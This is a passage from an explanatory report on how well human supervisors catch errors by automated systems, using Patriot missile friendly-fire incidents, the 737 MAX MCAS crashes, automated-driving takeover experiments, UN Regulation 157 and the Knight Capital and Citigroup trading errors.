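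From then on, the only way to save White was to abort the interceptors in flight. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer because it believed there had been enough evidence to abort them. Hawley considers this hindsight, since he doubts the launch crew ever knew they had engaged an F/A-18. Central Command announced it would discipline nobody.

The explanations for the false missile differ too. Central Command concluded that the operators had mistaken White's aircraft for a missile. Hawley writes that radar interference had produced a track where no missile existed, and that the interceptor's seeker, finding no missile, locked on to the F/A-18, which happened to be there. An alert crew ought to be able to recognize a mislabeled aircraft from its speed, but might not recognize a phantom track that seems to move like a missile. Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders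 were working, so it may never be clear which explanation is right.

Some people in the Army already knew about false tracks. Riggs cites an internal Army report on a Patriot battery in Jordan that had seen them before the invasion, but whose experience never reached the units in Kuwait supporting the Marines. Riggs had also travelled with the battalion of the crew that shot down White, and watched phantom missiles appear on its screens. Once, an employee of Raytheon, the manufacturer, burst in shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. They said afterwards that they had nearly hit a Navy F/A-18. The company's trainer could not make the system reproduce the false tracks, so crews could not practise recognising them.

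Crews held fire in two similar cases. About 100 miles farther back, Alpha Battery saw the other F/A-18 in White's flight change from an unknown object to a ballistic missile on its screen. According to Riggs's sources, it had orders to launch, but its officers had more time than Echo Battery's, examined the flight data and held fire. On 3 April, the day after it shot White down, Echo saw fifteen missiles on its screen at once. It had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the display and did nothing. Two anecdotes cannot show how much Alpha's extra time or Echo's distrust mattered, and fifteen simultaneous missiles are easier to disbelieve than one. Still, the two cases suggest that the same soldiers with the same equipment could catch errors when the conditions changed.

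### One minute or ten seconds

Published figures for how long the crew had before firing on the Tornado differ at least sixfold. The Ministry of Defence says the crew had "about one minute to decide whether to engage". Hawley (2007) puts it at "less than 10 seconds" in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its users.

Neither source gives a start or an end for its interval. The British figure appears in a paragraph on firing doctrine, alongside the remark that a delay would probably have led to reclassification. Hawley's figure appears in a passage about whether a proposed new command post could make decisions fast enough. His sentence is about engaging ballistic missiles, although the software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire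 Prevention*, sets the movements of the aircraft and the battery side by side but gives no times between detection and launch.

Both figures could be right. The minute might run from when the missile symbol first appeared to the last moment when an interceptor could have stopped a real missile. The ten seconds might be the time left after the crew had queried the object and received no reply, or the time they actually took. This is a guess that can't be checked against the public record.

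Both sources' figures are probably the crew's deadline for firing at what they believed was a missile, which is not necessarily the time they had to stop the mistake. The crew had no obvious sign that the classification was wrong, because the software counted the missing IFF reply as evidence of a missile. The last chance to stop the mistake also came after launch, when an operator could still abort the interceptor.

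The discrepancy would change the conclusion of a safety assessment. Suppose the time a crew needs to open the speed data, read it and decide is normally distributed, with a mean of 20 seconds and a standard deviation of eight. The crew would almost always finish within the British figure of a minute, but only about 11% of the time within Hawley's ten seconds. An assessor who used the British figure would conclude that Patriot crews can check a target before firing, while one who used Hawley's would conclude that they usually cannot.

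There is not even a disputed number for the F/A-18. Riggs writes only of "precious seconds" before the predicted impact. If Hawley's account is right, the interval between the order to ready the launchers and the automatic launch was too short to matter, because the person who gave the order did not know it had started a countdown.

### Two engagements out of eleven

US Patriot units fired on eleven targets in the war, two of which were friendly aircraft. Hawley and others give this as a rate of 18%. With so few cases, an exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%. Even that range assumes the eleven events were independent and carried the same risk, but the batteries shared the same software and the Army changed its procedures after the Tornado's loss.

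The percentage also depends on how many real missiles the crews engaged. Iraq fired at least fifteen ballistic missiles, of which Patriot engaged nine and ignored six that were heading for areas that did not need defending, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. If crews had engaged 200 real missiles and made the same two mistakes, the rate would have been 1%, but the same number of airmen would have died.

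The Defense Science Board noted that coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot batteries, creating millions of chances for a battery to observe a friendly aircraft. The two shootdowns amount to about one per 20,000 sorties. The Board argued that when friendly aircraft outnumber enemy missiles by 4,000 to one, even a very small chance of misclassification will produce some wrong targets. It added that if a crew sees few real missiles, these wrong targets will make up a large share of what the system proposes to shoot.

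Neither denominator gives the crews' catch rate, which requires counting every time the system wrongly proposed to fire on a friendly aircraft or a phantom, including the times somebody stopped it. Neither calculation includes Alpha Battery's decision to hold fire. Riggs reports hundreds of false tracks during the war, but nobody has published how many would have led to a launch if the operators had done nothing.

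### An assumption that nobody tested

In 2004 Vane asked Hawley's team how the Army had reached a point where such shootdowns were almost inevitable. The team spent the summer and autumn reading the inquiries' documents, interviewing people who knew the system and watching crews train. The Army called the work the Patriot Vigilance project.

The team learned that prewar tests had revealed errors in how the software classified objects. The developers had not fully corrected these errors, and the crews' training had not included warnings about them. The Army had assumed that operators would make up for the software's mistakes, but according to Hawley's 2007 review, nobody ever verified this assumption in testing.

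The usual way of evaluating operators made the gap easy to miss. Testers relied heavily on questionnaires and interviews, which can help identify a confusing screen but are little use for predicting whether a soldier will reject a false missile. Hawley observes that operators new to a system often "don't know what they don't know". The Army's test planners also treated soldiers' performance as part of equipment support, separate from the performance of the system. When human errors turned up, officials tended to call them isolated training problems that units could fix later, and most were never fixed.

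In 2006, a new version of the software, Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6), addressed many of the faults that had surfaced in Iraq. The Army also tested a larger command post, modelled on the control rooms of Navy warships, because it had concluded that two people in a van could no longer run engagements alone. Hawley's team helped evaluate the test and wanted to know whether the new post gave people a better picture of the situation and whether it could do so quickly enough.

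The team became worried before the test because the unit was completing its training events without reaching the required level of performance. During the test, crews again shot down simulated friendly aircraft, and tracks dropped out or merged wrongly and network links failed much as they had in Iraq. Hawley calls such events "all-too-frequent" but gives no count, so his account provides no catch rate. The poor preparation also makes the cause hard to isolate. Better-trained crews might have caught more of the errors, in which case the test is weak evidence against the software. But if the Army sends crews to war with similar training, the results are a reasonable guide to how they will perform there.

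The Army Evaluation Center found that PDB-6 required more skill than the Army's training standard provided, but according to Hawley, the request to release the software to units mostly left out the human problems. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley quotes the Pentagon's director of operational testing making the same complaint about training after a later Patriot test. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the kinds of errors seen in Iraq still occurred when tests departed from the script.

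Much of this comes from Hawley, who warned the Army about automation in air defence in an unpublished 1992 paper and later felt vindicated. He also counts his own profession among those that failed to raise the alarm, which makes his account harder to dismiss as a grievance. The full reports of the official inquiries remain classified, but the Defense Science Board reviewed Patriot separately and reached a similar view of the crews' role.

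### Can anyone supervise such a system reliably?

Hawley's first recommendations, in 2004, were to give operators more effective control and develop more expert crews. By 2017 he was less hopeful, and wrote that asking people to reliably supervise a complex automated system was in many respects "an unreasonable performance expectation".

Hawley argues that a supervisor must stay attentive through long periods when nothing happens and understand the wider situation well enough to know when the machine is wrong. Automation makes both harder, because it leaves people with little to do and takes away the practice they would learn from. Simulators help less than expected, since the extreme situations in which people most need to intervene are the hardest to recreate. The Army also moves soldiers to other posts before they become expert. Hawley considers an automated system with a badly trained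 crew to be fully automatic in practice. He is scathing about the official requirement of "positive human control", which he says nobody has clearly defined and which developers may consider satisfied by "a warm body" at the console.

Hawley supports highly automated defences against attacks by many ballistic missiles at once, and accepts that there is no alternative. A crew that has to approve each shot may not keep up, and every missile it misses can kill people on the ground. He also warns that crews can trust a system too little. The Air Force's response to the loss of the F/A-18 shows the danger of caution. It barred Patriot batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific permission, although ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to ask. Hawley believes this took Patriot out of the war. The rule was never tested, because no more ballistic missiles came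 for Patriot to shoot at.

The Defense Science Board accepted that defending against a heavy missile attack would need a largely automatic design. It considered that design a poor match for Iraq, where crews faced nine missiles in thirty days, and recommended a protocol with more human oversight and control, along with training that included confusing scenarios and surprises. It also wanted the military to repair the encrypted IFF system, which had performed badly in exercises, share radar information better, and give returning aircraft safe corridors. If Hawley is right about the limits of supervision, these last three measures may be more valuable than the others, because they reduce the number of errors a crew has to catch.

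A compromise of using automatic mode against missiles and semi-automatic mode against aircraft would have failed in 2003, because the software had labelled the aircraft as missiles. Commanders need some other basis for choosing the mode, such as how many missiles the enemy can launch at once and how many friendly aircraft are nearby. Even this gives no good answer when both numbers are high, and the Board expected future wars to combine missile attacks with crowded skies.

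The Army later added a feature called Weapon Safe, which keeps the launchers ready but requires an operator's explicit consent to each engagement. It removes the confusion in the order that led to White's death, because preparing to fire no longer counts as permission to fire. It would probably not have saved the Tornado if the Patriot crew did choose to fire, because they saw what they believed was a missile coming at them.

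### Later shootdowns

Late on 21 December 2024, Greenwich time, the US cruiser Gettysburg mistook Navy F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea for anti-ship missiles fired by Yemen's Houthi forces. It launched two missiles within about a minute, according to a Marine Corps Times (2025) report on the Navy's investigation. One destroyed an aircraft, whose crew ejected and survived, and the other passed within a couple of plane lengths of its target. Someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us." The strike group's battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

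Those five minutes measure how long the command took to react after the firing began. An order would have had to take effect within about one minute to prevent the second launch. Neither figure shows how long the cruiser's captain had to decide before the first launch, and none of these published accounts gives that time. Fortune (2024) noted at the time that Houthi attacks had sometimes left sailors "just seconds", but this was a general remark about earlier attacks.

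Investigators found repeated failures of the ship's IFF system and of the data link that shared aircraft positions, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The sailors on watch did not know their IFF was not working. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage until shortly before the shots so that a helicopter could land, and it had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with its strike group. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators faulted the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, but put most of the blame on the captain's decision to fire. The crew's reliance on the technology resembles automation bias, though the investigators describe a human decision to shoot rather than automatic firing.

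Less is known about the three US F-15E fighters that Kuwaiti air defences shot down in March 2026, early in the war with Iran (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reports that the US Congressional Research Service also lists them as losses to friendly fire. Investigators do not appear to have published how long the Kuwaiti crews had to decide or whether automation played any part. On 6 December 2026, in a preliminary assessment, the US military attributed the loss of an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz two days earlier to "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. The full investigation was still under way when Pitas and Lang (2026) reported this in *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*.

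## How quickly pilots and drivers take back control

The US Army never tested its assumption that Patriot crews would make up for their software's mistakes. While developing the 737 MAX airliner, Boeing did use a simulator to test how pilots would handle a fault in the flight-control software, but it left out most of the warnings that a real crew would face. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

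### A pilot who acts "immediately"

The software, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), operated when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If either of two sensors showed the nose too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. To stop it permanently, the crew had to carry out the "runaway stabilizer" procedure by flipping two cutout switches and then adjusting the stabilizer by hand.

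In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (NTSB, 2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board examined Boeing's assumption that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted stabilizer movement and take "immediate action" to relieve the extra force on the controls. The wording came from guidance by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which assumed that pilots would act so promptly that these forces would not last "for any significant duration". Neither phrase gives a number of seconds. An engineer could have checked a figure of three seconds against simulator recordings, but it is unclear how slow a response would have to be to no longer count as "immediate".

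Boeing used the assumption to decide how serious an unwanted MCAS activation would be. It rated the fault "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", meaning that the fault might add to the crew's workload or make the aircraft harder to control. The rating determined how much protection the design needed, so the reliability Boeing required of the equipment depended on how quickly it assumed pilots would respond.

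In the simulator, Boeing moved the stabilizer as fast and for as long as MCAS would have. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning, feel the control column getting heavier and watch the nose drop. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to study the pilots' response to unwanted MCAS activation whatever the cause, so it did not simulate a particular one.

The cause of a real fault, though, can also set off other alarms. On both aircraft that crashed, a sensor gave a false high reading. That reading also activated the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and produced alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude displays disagreed. The airline crews therefore had several problems to recognise, compared with one for Boeing's test pilots, and had to work out which procedure to carry out first.

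### Three crews and one kind of fault

The fault occurred on three flights. The first crew, who flew the Lion Air aircraft on the trip before its crash, landed safely. They countered several nose-down movements, noticed the pattern and flipped the cutout switches. When the captain turned the switches back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he turned them off again and the crew adjusted the stabilizer by hand for the rest of the flight.

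On the next flight, the first nose-down movement lasted ten seconds. The new crew reversed it, and another movement began about five seconds later. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes, then retracted them. Over the next six minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The crew countered every push, but they only partly countered the last few.

The Ethiopian Airlines captain began to counter a nine-second movement about three seconds after it ended, or roughly twelve seconds after it started. After the second movement, the crew discussed the cutout switches and used them. By then the aircraft was so badly out of trim that they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About half a minute before impact, the recorder picked up two brief electrical adjustments, which suggests the switches were back on. MCAS activated again five seconds later.

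The Lion Air crew would have scored well on a test of reaction time, since they responded to one push after another. But they were treating a symptom, and to stop the fault they had to understand that the stabilizer was running away, in the middle of a stall warning and conflicting instruments. Three crews are too few to estimate how long this takes, but enough to refute the assumption that a trained crew will do it immediately. According to the NTSB, even the crew that landed safely did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

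Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive describing the symptoms and telling pilots to leave the switches in the cutout position for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian aircraft crashed four months later. In its September 2019 report, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the FAA to have Boeing and other manufacturers reassess their assumptions about pilots, taking all the accompanying alerts into account. It also asked the FAA to develop methods for validating such assumptions, require those methods in certification, and set standards for displays that show crews what to do first. The FAA and industry had already reported in a joint 2002 study that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design.

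The FAA first said it would review the recommendations, the Daily Herald reported. The agency cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, with revised MCAS software that compares both sensors and new training for pilots. The software change probably matters more, because it makes the fault less likely and so safety depends less on how quickly a crew can diagnose it.

### A standard takeover experiment

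Car researchers have spent years measuring the kind of response that Boeing assumed. In a typical experiment, a simulated car drives itself while the person at the wheel does something distracting. An alarm, called a *takeover request*, then signals the person to take over. When it sounds, a hazard is a fixed number of seconds away, an interval called the *time budget*. Researchers measure *takeover time*, usually from the alarm to the first deliberate steering or braking, and assess how well the person handles the car afterwards.

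The time budget is the time available if the alarm is the first sign of trouble. Takeover time is only part of the time required, because the car still has to slow down or change lanes after the driver acts. A driver who first touches the brake 4.9 seconds into a five-second budget will crash despite having taken over within the budget.

*“Take over!”* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that many later researchers imitated. The researchers put 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator on a three-lane motorway at 120 km/h. They told the participants that the automation was flawless and needed no watching, and gave them a visual task on a tablet or a screen in the centre console. After about 14 minutes, the car in front swerved aside, revealing a crash in their lane. A tone sounded and an icon lit up at the same moment. Half the participants were five seconds from the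 crash and half were seven. Another group drove the same route manually, with no alarm.

Some participants looked up early or had technical problems, which left 15 people in the five-second group, 13 in the seven-second group and 13 manual drivers. The table gives averages, with standard deviations in brackets. The acceleration figures combine braking and swerving, so a high value means the driver braked or swerved hard.

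| Measure | Five seconds | Seven seconds |
|---|---|---|
| First deliberate braking | 2.06 s (0.34) | 3.10 s (0.66) |
| First deliberate steering | 2.27 s (0.66) | 3.65 s (1.33) |
| Acceleration after automated driving | 6.81 m/s² (3.29) | 5.67 m/s² (3.94) |
| Acceleration in manual driving | 2.89 m/s² (1.52) | 1.78 m/s² (0.46) |

Drivers given seven seconds to take over instead of five used about half of the extra time before braking, and over half before steering. Those given five seconds checked their mirrors and blind spot less, and in three cases they stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder. The middle lane was always empty, so changing lanes without looking never caused a collision.

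The experiment's evidence that automation worsens driving is stronger than its evidence that the shorter warning does. Drivers who had been using the automation accelerated two to three times as hard as manual drivers with the same time budget, a statistically significant difference. The difference between the five- and seven-second groups was not significant. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) cites other experiments that also found fast but hazardous braking or steering when drivers had little time or a heavy mental load.

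### Why less time makes people faster and worse

People don't normally react as fast as they can. If the hazard is far enough away, a driver can look around, check the mirrors and sit up properly before touching the controls. These steps lengthen the takeover time but make the manoeuvre safer. With less time, the driver skips some of them. Gold and colleagues interpret much of the braking in their experiment as drivers slowing down to give themselves time to decide what to do.

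Part of the effect comes from how researchers calculate the average. If the car hits the obstacle after five seconds, researchers can't record a six-second takeover, and drivers who never respond have no takeover time. Zhang and colleagues note that the reported averages leave these drivers out. A short time budget can therefore lower the average by excluding the slowest drivers, even if everyone else responds as quickly as before.

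A low average takeover time is therefore a poor target for a designer. It could mean that drivers were alert, that the situation was so urgent they acted without looking, or that the slowest drivers crashed and were left out of the average. To tell these apart, a designer also needs the number of failures and some measure of how well people drove.

### The slow tail

Zhang and colleagues collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. The standard deviation describes how the averages of different experimental groups vary. Drivers within each group vary as well, so these figures don't show that most drivers take between one and four seconds.

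How much drivers' response times vary depends on the situation. In one study, people braking at a bright red stop sign took an average of 0.87 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.24. In another, where the car counted down from 60 seconds, they took an average of 19.8 seconds, with a standard deviation of 9.3. Across the studies that reported both figures, the mean and standard deviation had a correlation of 0.82. Conditions that slow the average driver therefore also tend to increase the differences between drivers, and the slowest may take much longer than the average suggests.

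Takeover times also have a lopsided distribution, because nobody can respond in less than zero seconds but some people take very long. Suppose drivers average 2.7 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. If their times followed a symmetrical bell curve, about 2,100 in a million takeovers would take more than seven seconds. If they followed a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail on the slow side, about 18,000 would, even with the same mean and standard deviation. A manufacturer that wrongly assumed a bell curve would therefore expect far too few late responses.

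Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, criticised designers for relying on means and medians. They had 26 people in a simulator take back control from the automation at 70 mph with no emergency or deadline, as they might before leaving a motorway. Participants watched the automation in some drives and read a newspaper in others. Reading made their responses slower and more variable. The times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* (Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues) gives the median as 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer than in studies with time pressure, depending on what the driver was doing.

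The person who took 25.7 seconds was in no danger and may have finished a paragraph first, so the result doesn't show that they would need that long with a crashed lorry ahead. It does matter for planned handovers, where the driver may see no reason to hurry but the car still eventually reaches its exit.

Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same studies, which gives better evidence of cause. Holding a phone or tablet added an average of 1.33 seconds to takeover time. People took over about 1.4 seconds faster with an audible alarm than with a purely visual one, though only a few studies tested this. They were also about a second faster the second time they had to take over. Because 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under several conditions, repetition may have shortened many of the reported times. Real drivers may go months between emergencies, so their first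 response is usually the relevant one.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Most of these experiments took place in simulators, where participants faced no risk of injury from a crash. Only five of the studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. Some newer tests have taken place on roads, with mixed results.

*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) measured how much warning two production cars gave when they could no longer keep their lane. On average, one car alerted the driver 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Even the fastest of the 520 average takeover times that Zhang and colleagues collected, 0.69 seconds, would have been too slow. The alarm was therefore of almost no use, though a driver who was already watching the road might have noticed the drift earlier.

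In November 2024, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues tested eight Dutch driving assessors in real traffic jams, and describe the results in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* The assessors sat at a dummy steering wheel in the back of a car that seemed to drive itself, while a hidden driver controlled it. They kept scanning the traffic throughout and made 43 takeovers without a request. However, the researchers had told them that their main task was to monitor the system and had asked them to describe aloud what they saw, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether experts would stay alert if the car let them relax, for example by watching a film.

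Bazilinskyy and colleagues also cite road studies in which people responded faster than in simulators. Another study they cite found that after a takeover, drivers needed at least 15 seconds before they watched the road ahead as much as in normal driving. So a driver can be steering within three seconds and still be catching up on the traffic 15 seconds later.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles to find out how much time a car should give its driver to take back control. Many experiments allow seven seconds, but some researchers consider this too short for most drivers. Recommendations ranged from five to 15 seconds. In the examples the review compared, drivers took over in 2.65 seconds on average, and the recommended time budget was on average six seconds longer. Most of the recommended time was therefore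 a margin for slow drivers and for the manoeuvre.

Warning drivers earlier does not always help. Liang and colleagues caution that a driver who gets an alarm long before anything happens may take it for a false one and ignore it. They propose that the car predict each driver's takeover time from signs such as where the driver is looking, then add a margin. This could suit both an attentive driver and one using a laptop, but the car would give the least time to a driver it had wrongly judged to be alert.

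### When nobody responds

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets rules for cars that keep their lane on motorways without the driver's supervision. It took effect in January 2021 and allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, which an amendment raised to 130 km/h from January 2023. To hand control back to the driver, the car must issue a *transition demand*. If the driver does not take over, the car must start a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, which in the simplest case means slowing to a stop in its lane.

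The car must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before starting this manoeuvre, according to *The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020), which relies on a draft of the regulation. Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time in most experiments, and an earlier review discussed by Zhang and colleagues considered it adequate. But it is far below the 25.7 seconds that Eriksson and Stanton recorded. This gap is acceptable because the car carries out the manoeuvre itself when a driver is too slow, and a driver who took that long would probably find it already stationary.

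This protection requires the car to detect hazards from far away. At 130 km/h it travels about 360 metres in ten seconds. If it then brakes at a moderate 4 m/s², it needs another 160 metres to stop, which brings the total to more than half a kilometre. At 60 km/h the total is about 200 metres. A map can give that much warning of a motorway exit, but not of a car about to pull into the lane. Pipkorn points out that an unsupervised system has to handle such sudden hazards itself.

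The manoeuvre is itself risky because a stationary car on a motorway is a hazard to everyone behind it. According to Bazilinskyy and colleagues, this is why the higher speed limit applies only to systems that can change lanes during the manoeuvre.

The UNECE regulation also requires built-in screens that the driver is using for other things to switch off when the car issues a transition demand, so that the driver responds sooner. This rule doesn't cover handheld phones, the distraction that most clearly slowed people in the meta-analysis.

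In June 2026, the same UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, including a shared method for validating their safety, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Regulation 157, which covers cars that still hand control to a person, remains a useful model for other kinds of oversight because it sets a minimum response time and specifies what the machine must do when that time runs out. A company that gives its reviewers ten seconds to object to an action could do the same if the action can wait, because reviewers who need longer have no protection if the machine goes ahead after ten seconds.

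### Responding to an alarm and noticing an error

Other organisations can borrow methods from takeover experiments, such as measuring the whole distribution of response times, counting the people who never respond, and checking whether fast responses were also correct. They should pay particular attention to each person's first attempt, because a reviewer who has just practised stopping the machine will be faster than one who has not had to for months.

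The specific takeover times measured in drivers do not apply to people reviewing a machine's proposals. An alarm tells the driver that something is wrong and that they must act. A request for review looks much the same whether the proposal is harmless or disastrous, so the reviewer first has to notice the error. Takeover experiments do not measure how long that takes or whether it happens at all.

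Nearly every alarm in these experiments is genuine. Participants can do well by taking over whenever they hear a tone, so the results don't include a false-alarm rate or a measure of sensitivity. By contrast, the 737 MAX crews faced many alarms, several of which were misleading and none of which identified the fault.

Pipkorn's two test-track experiments suggest that an alarm makes a large difference to whether drivers respond in time. In one, drivers supervised a car that steered and controlled its own speed, and met a hazard without warning. A third of them responded late or not at all, and crashed. In the other, the car drove without supervision and asked the driver to take over shortly before the hazard came into view. Every driver took control and none crashed.

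The alarm may not be the only reason drivers did better in the second experiment, because they were back in control before they could see the hazard. But the drivers who crashed had been supervising the car, as the rules for such systems require. Pipkorn suggests that some of them did not realise they needed to act, perhaps because they expected the car to avoid the hazard. Drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel should have needed less time to steer, but they crashed as often as those who did not have to.

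## Trading firms whose staff could not stop their own orders in time

On the morning of 1 August 2012, staff at Knight Capital received 97 automated emails about a software fault, but nobody had the job of reading them. Knight, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because of the fault. Ten years later, a trader at Citigroup in London clicked past a list of 711 warnings and sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake. Regulators published the times of the main events in both cases, so readers can see which part of each intervention was slow.

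### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The fault was in Knight's router, a program that splits a customer's order into smaller *child orders* and sends them to exchanges. The router should stop once the child orders have filled the original. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted the shares Power Peg had traded, and never retested the function. If anything switched Power Peg back on, it would send child orders indefinitely.

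In late July 2012, Knight began installing new code on the router's eight servers to replace Power Peg. The new code used the same on/off flag as Power Peg. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician missed one server and nobody checked the work. Knight settled without admitting or denying the commission's findings.

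From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, as the router processed orders for pre-market trading, Knight's system emailed a group of staff error messages that read "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not look at them when they arrived. Anyone who opened one would also have had to recognise the name of a function that Knight had not used for nine years, though they would have had up to 89 minutes to ask a colleague about it before the market opened.

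At 9:30, the eighth server began sending child orders in rapid succession. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but the router did not receive this information. In the next 45 minutes it sent more than 4 million orders to fill 212 customer orders, according to the SEC's press release. In its formal order, the SEC counted 4 million completed trades, so the number of orders sent may have been higher.

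When the market opened, Knight's senior staff noticed a large volume of trades building up in an account for trades that the firm's systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a limit of $2 million, but the monitoring screen did not display the limit or give any automatic warning. The screen also lagged when trading was heavy, making its figures inaccurate. Because the account collected trades from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where these had come from.

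Knight's technology team then looked for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. The team took the natural step of undoing the recent update, removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. This left the old Power Peg code on those servers, and incoming orders began activating it there too.

The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for such an incident and had not told its technology staff when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Without that guidance, staff tried to understand the fault before stopping it. Unlike a pilot, who has to keep flying while diagnosing a problem, a broker can disconnect a router without knowing why it is malfunctioning. An instruction to disconnect whenever the account passed, say, $50 million would have let staff act sooner by skipping most of the diagnosis. Disconnecting would also have delayed customers' legitimate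 orders, though the SEC does not say whether staff hesitated for that reason.

Knight's average loss was

$460 million ÷ 45 minutes ≈ $10.2 million a minute,

or about $170,000 a second. The loss did not necessarily grow at a steady rate. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. The final loss depended on the prices at which it could undo these trades. The faulty orders probably also sped up when the other seven servers began sending them.

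When harm accumulates, a more useful deadline depends on how much the firm can afford to lose. At the average rate of loss, a firm willing to lose $20 million would have had to stop the orders within two minutes of the opening. A single deadline based on whether stopping the router would still help is misleading, because it would have given the staff the full 45 minutes.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

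The Citigroup trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. A tool for building baskets of shares was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly into the bank's order system at 8:54 a.m. According to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the one for the dollar value. Each unit was worth $7,684, so the entry created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

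The trader checked the total in a field that normally multiplied the number of units by the index price. The price feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price and the field showed −58,000,000, which was the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

At 8:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 lines visible without scrolling. Some warnings were for *hard blocks*, limits that a trader cannot override, but most were for *soft blocks*, which a trader can dismiss. The trader could click "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings", and chose the second without scrolling through the list.

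There was a soft block for any basket worth more than $100 million, but its warning said only that the total value could not be found because market data was missing. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's bank supervisor, adds that this warning was at the bottom of the list. A trader would have had to go through some forty screens to reach it. However, many of the other warnings said that the order for a single stock exceeded $50 million. Any one of these should have raised suspicion, since the whole basket was supposed to be worth only $58 million.

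The hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the basket. The trader then clicked "OK" on a second pop-up, confirming the remaining 291 orders. These were worth about $196 billion, roughly 3,400 times the intended amount.

The second pop-up was short and contained the right number, so the length of the first cannot be the whole explanation. Habit may have played a part. After a smaller incident on the same desk in November 2020, a trader said that traders often received that system's warning about price limits because of problems with market data. Citigroup's internal auditors also found that year that managers were not monitoring how traders dismissed soft blocks, so the bank was unlikely to notice if dismissal had become routine.

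According to the FCA, another $7 billion of orders failed to enter the trading algorithm, which brought the total blocked to $255 billion. The algorithm began selling the other $189 billion at 8:56:40, in small portions that it would have spread over the rest of the day. Within six seconds, the bank's monitoring screen showed 284 alerts, one for each oversized order.

The team that usually watched this screen was on scheduled leave. At 8:48 it had handed over to a desk that mainly monitored orders from outside clients. That desk did not escalate the alerts. When European share prices fell, its staff answered clients' questions, and called other trading desks and read newswires to find out why. A second monitoring team used software that filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the desk at 9:31, received no reply and followed up four hours later.

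By then the trader had long since cancelled the order. At 9:07 they had looked at a risk screen to check that a junior colleague had booked the client's trade correctly. They expected a positive position of $1.075 billion, but saw a negative one of $800 million that was growing quickly. They found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 9:10:30. Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares in 13 countries. It lost $48 million, or about $3.5 million per minute of selling.

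The bank sold less than 1% of the $189 billion, mainly because the algorithm sold slowly and other automatic controls suspended 242 of the 284 orders while it ran. Its monitoring staff contributed little. One control, which suspended sales of any stock whose price had moved too far, stopped only eight orders. Staff had loosened its threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020, and nobody had reviewed it since.

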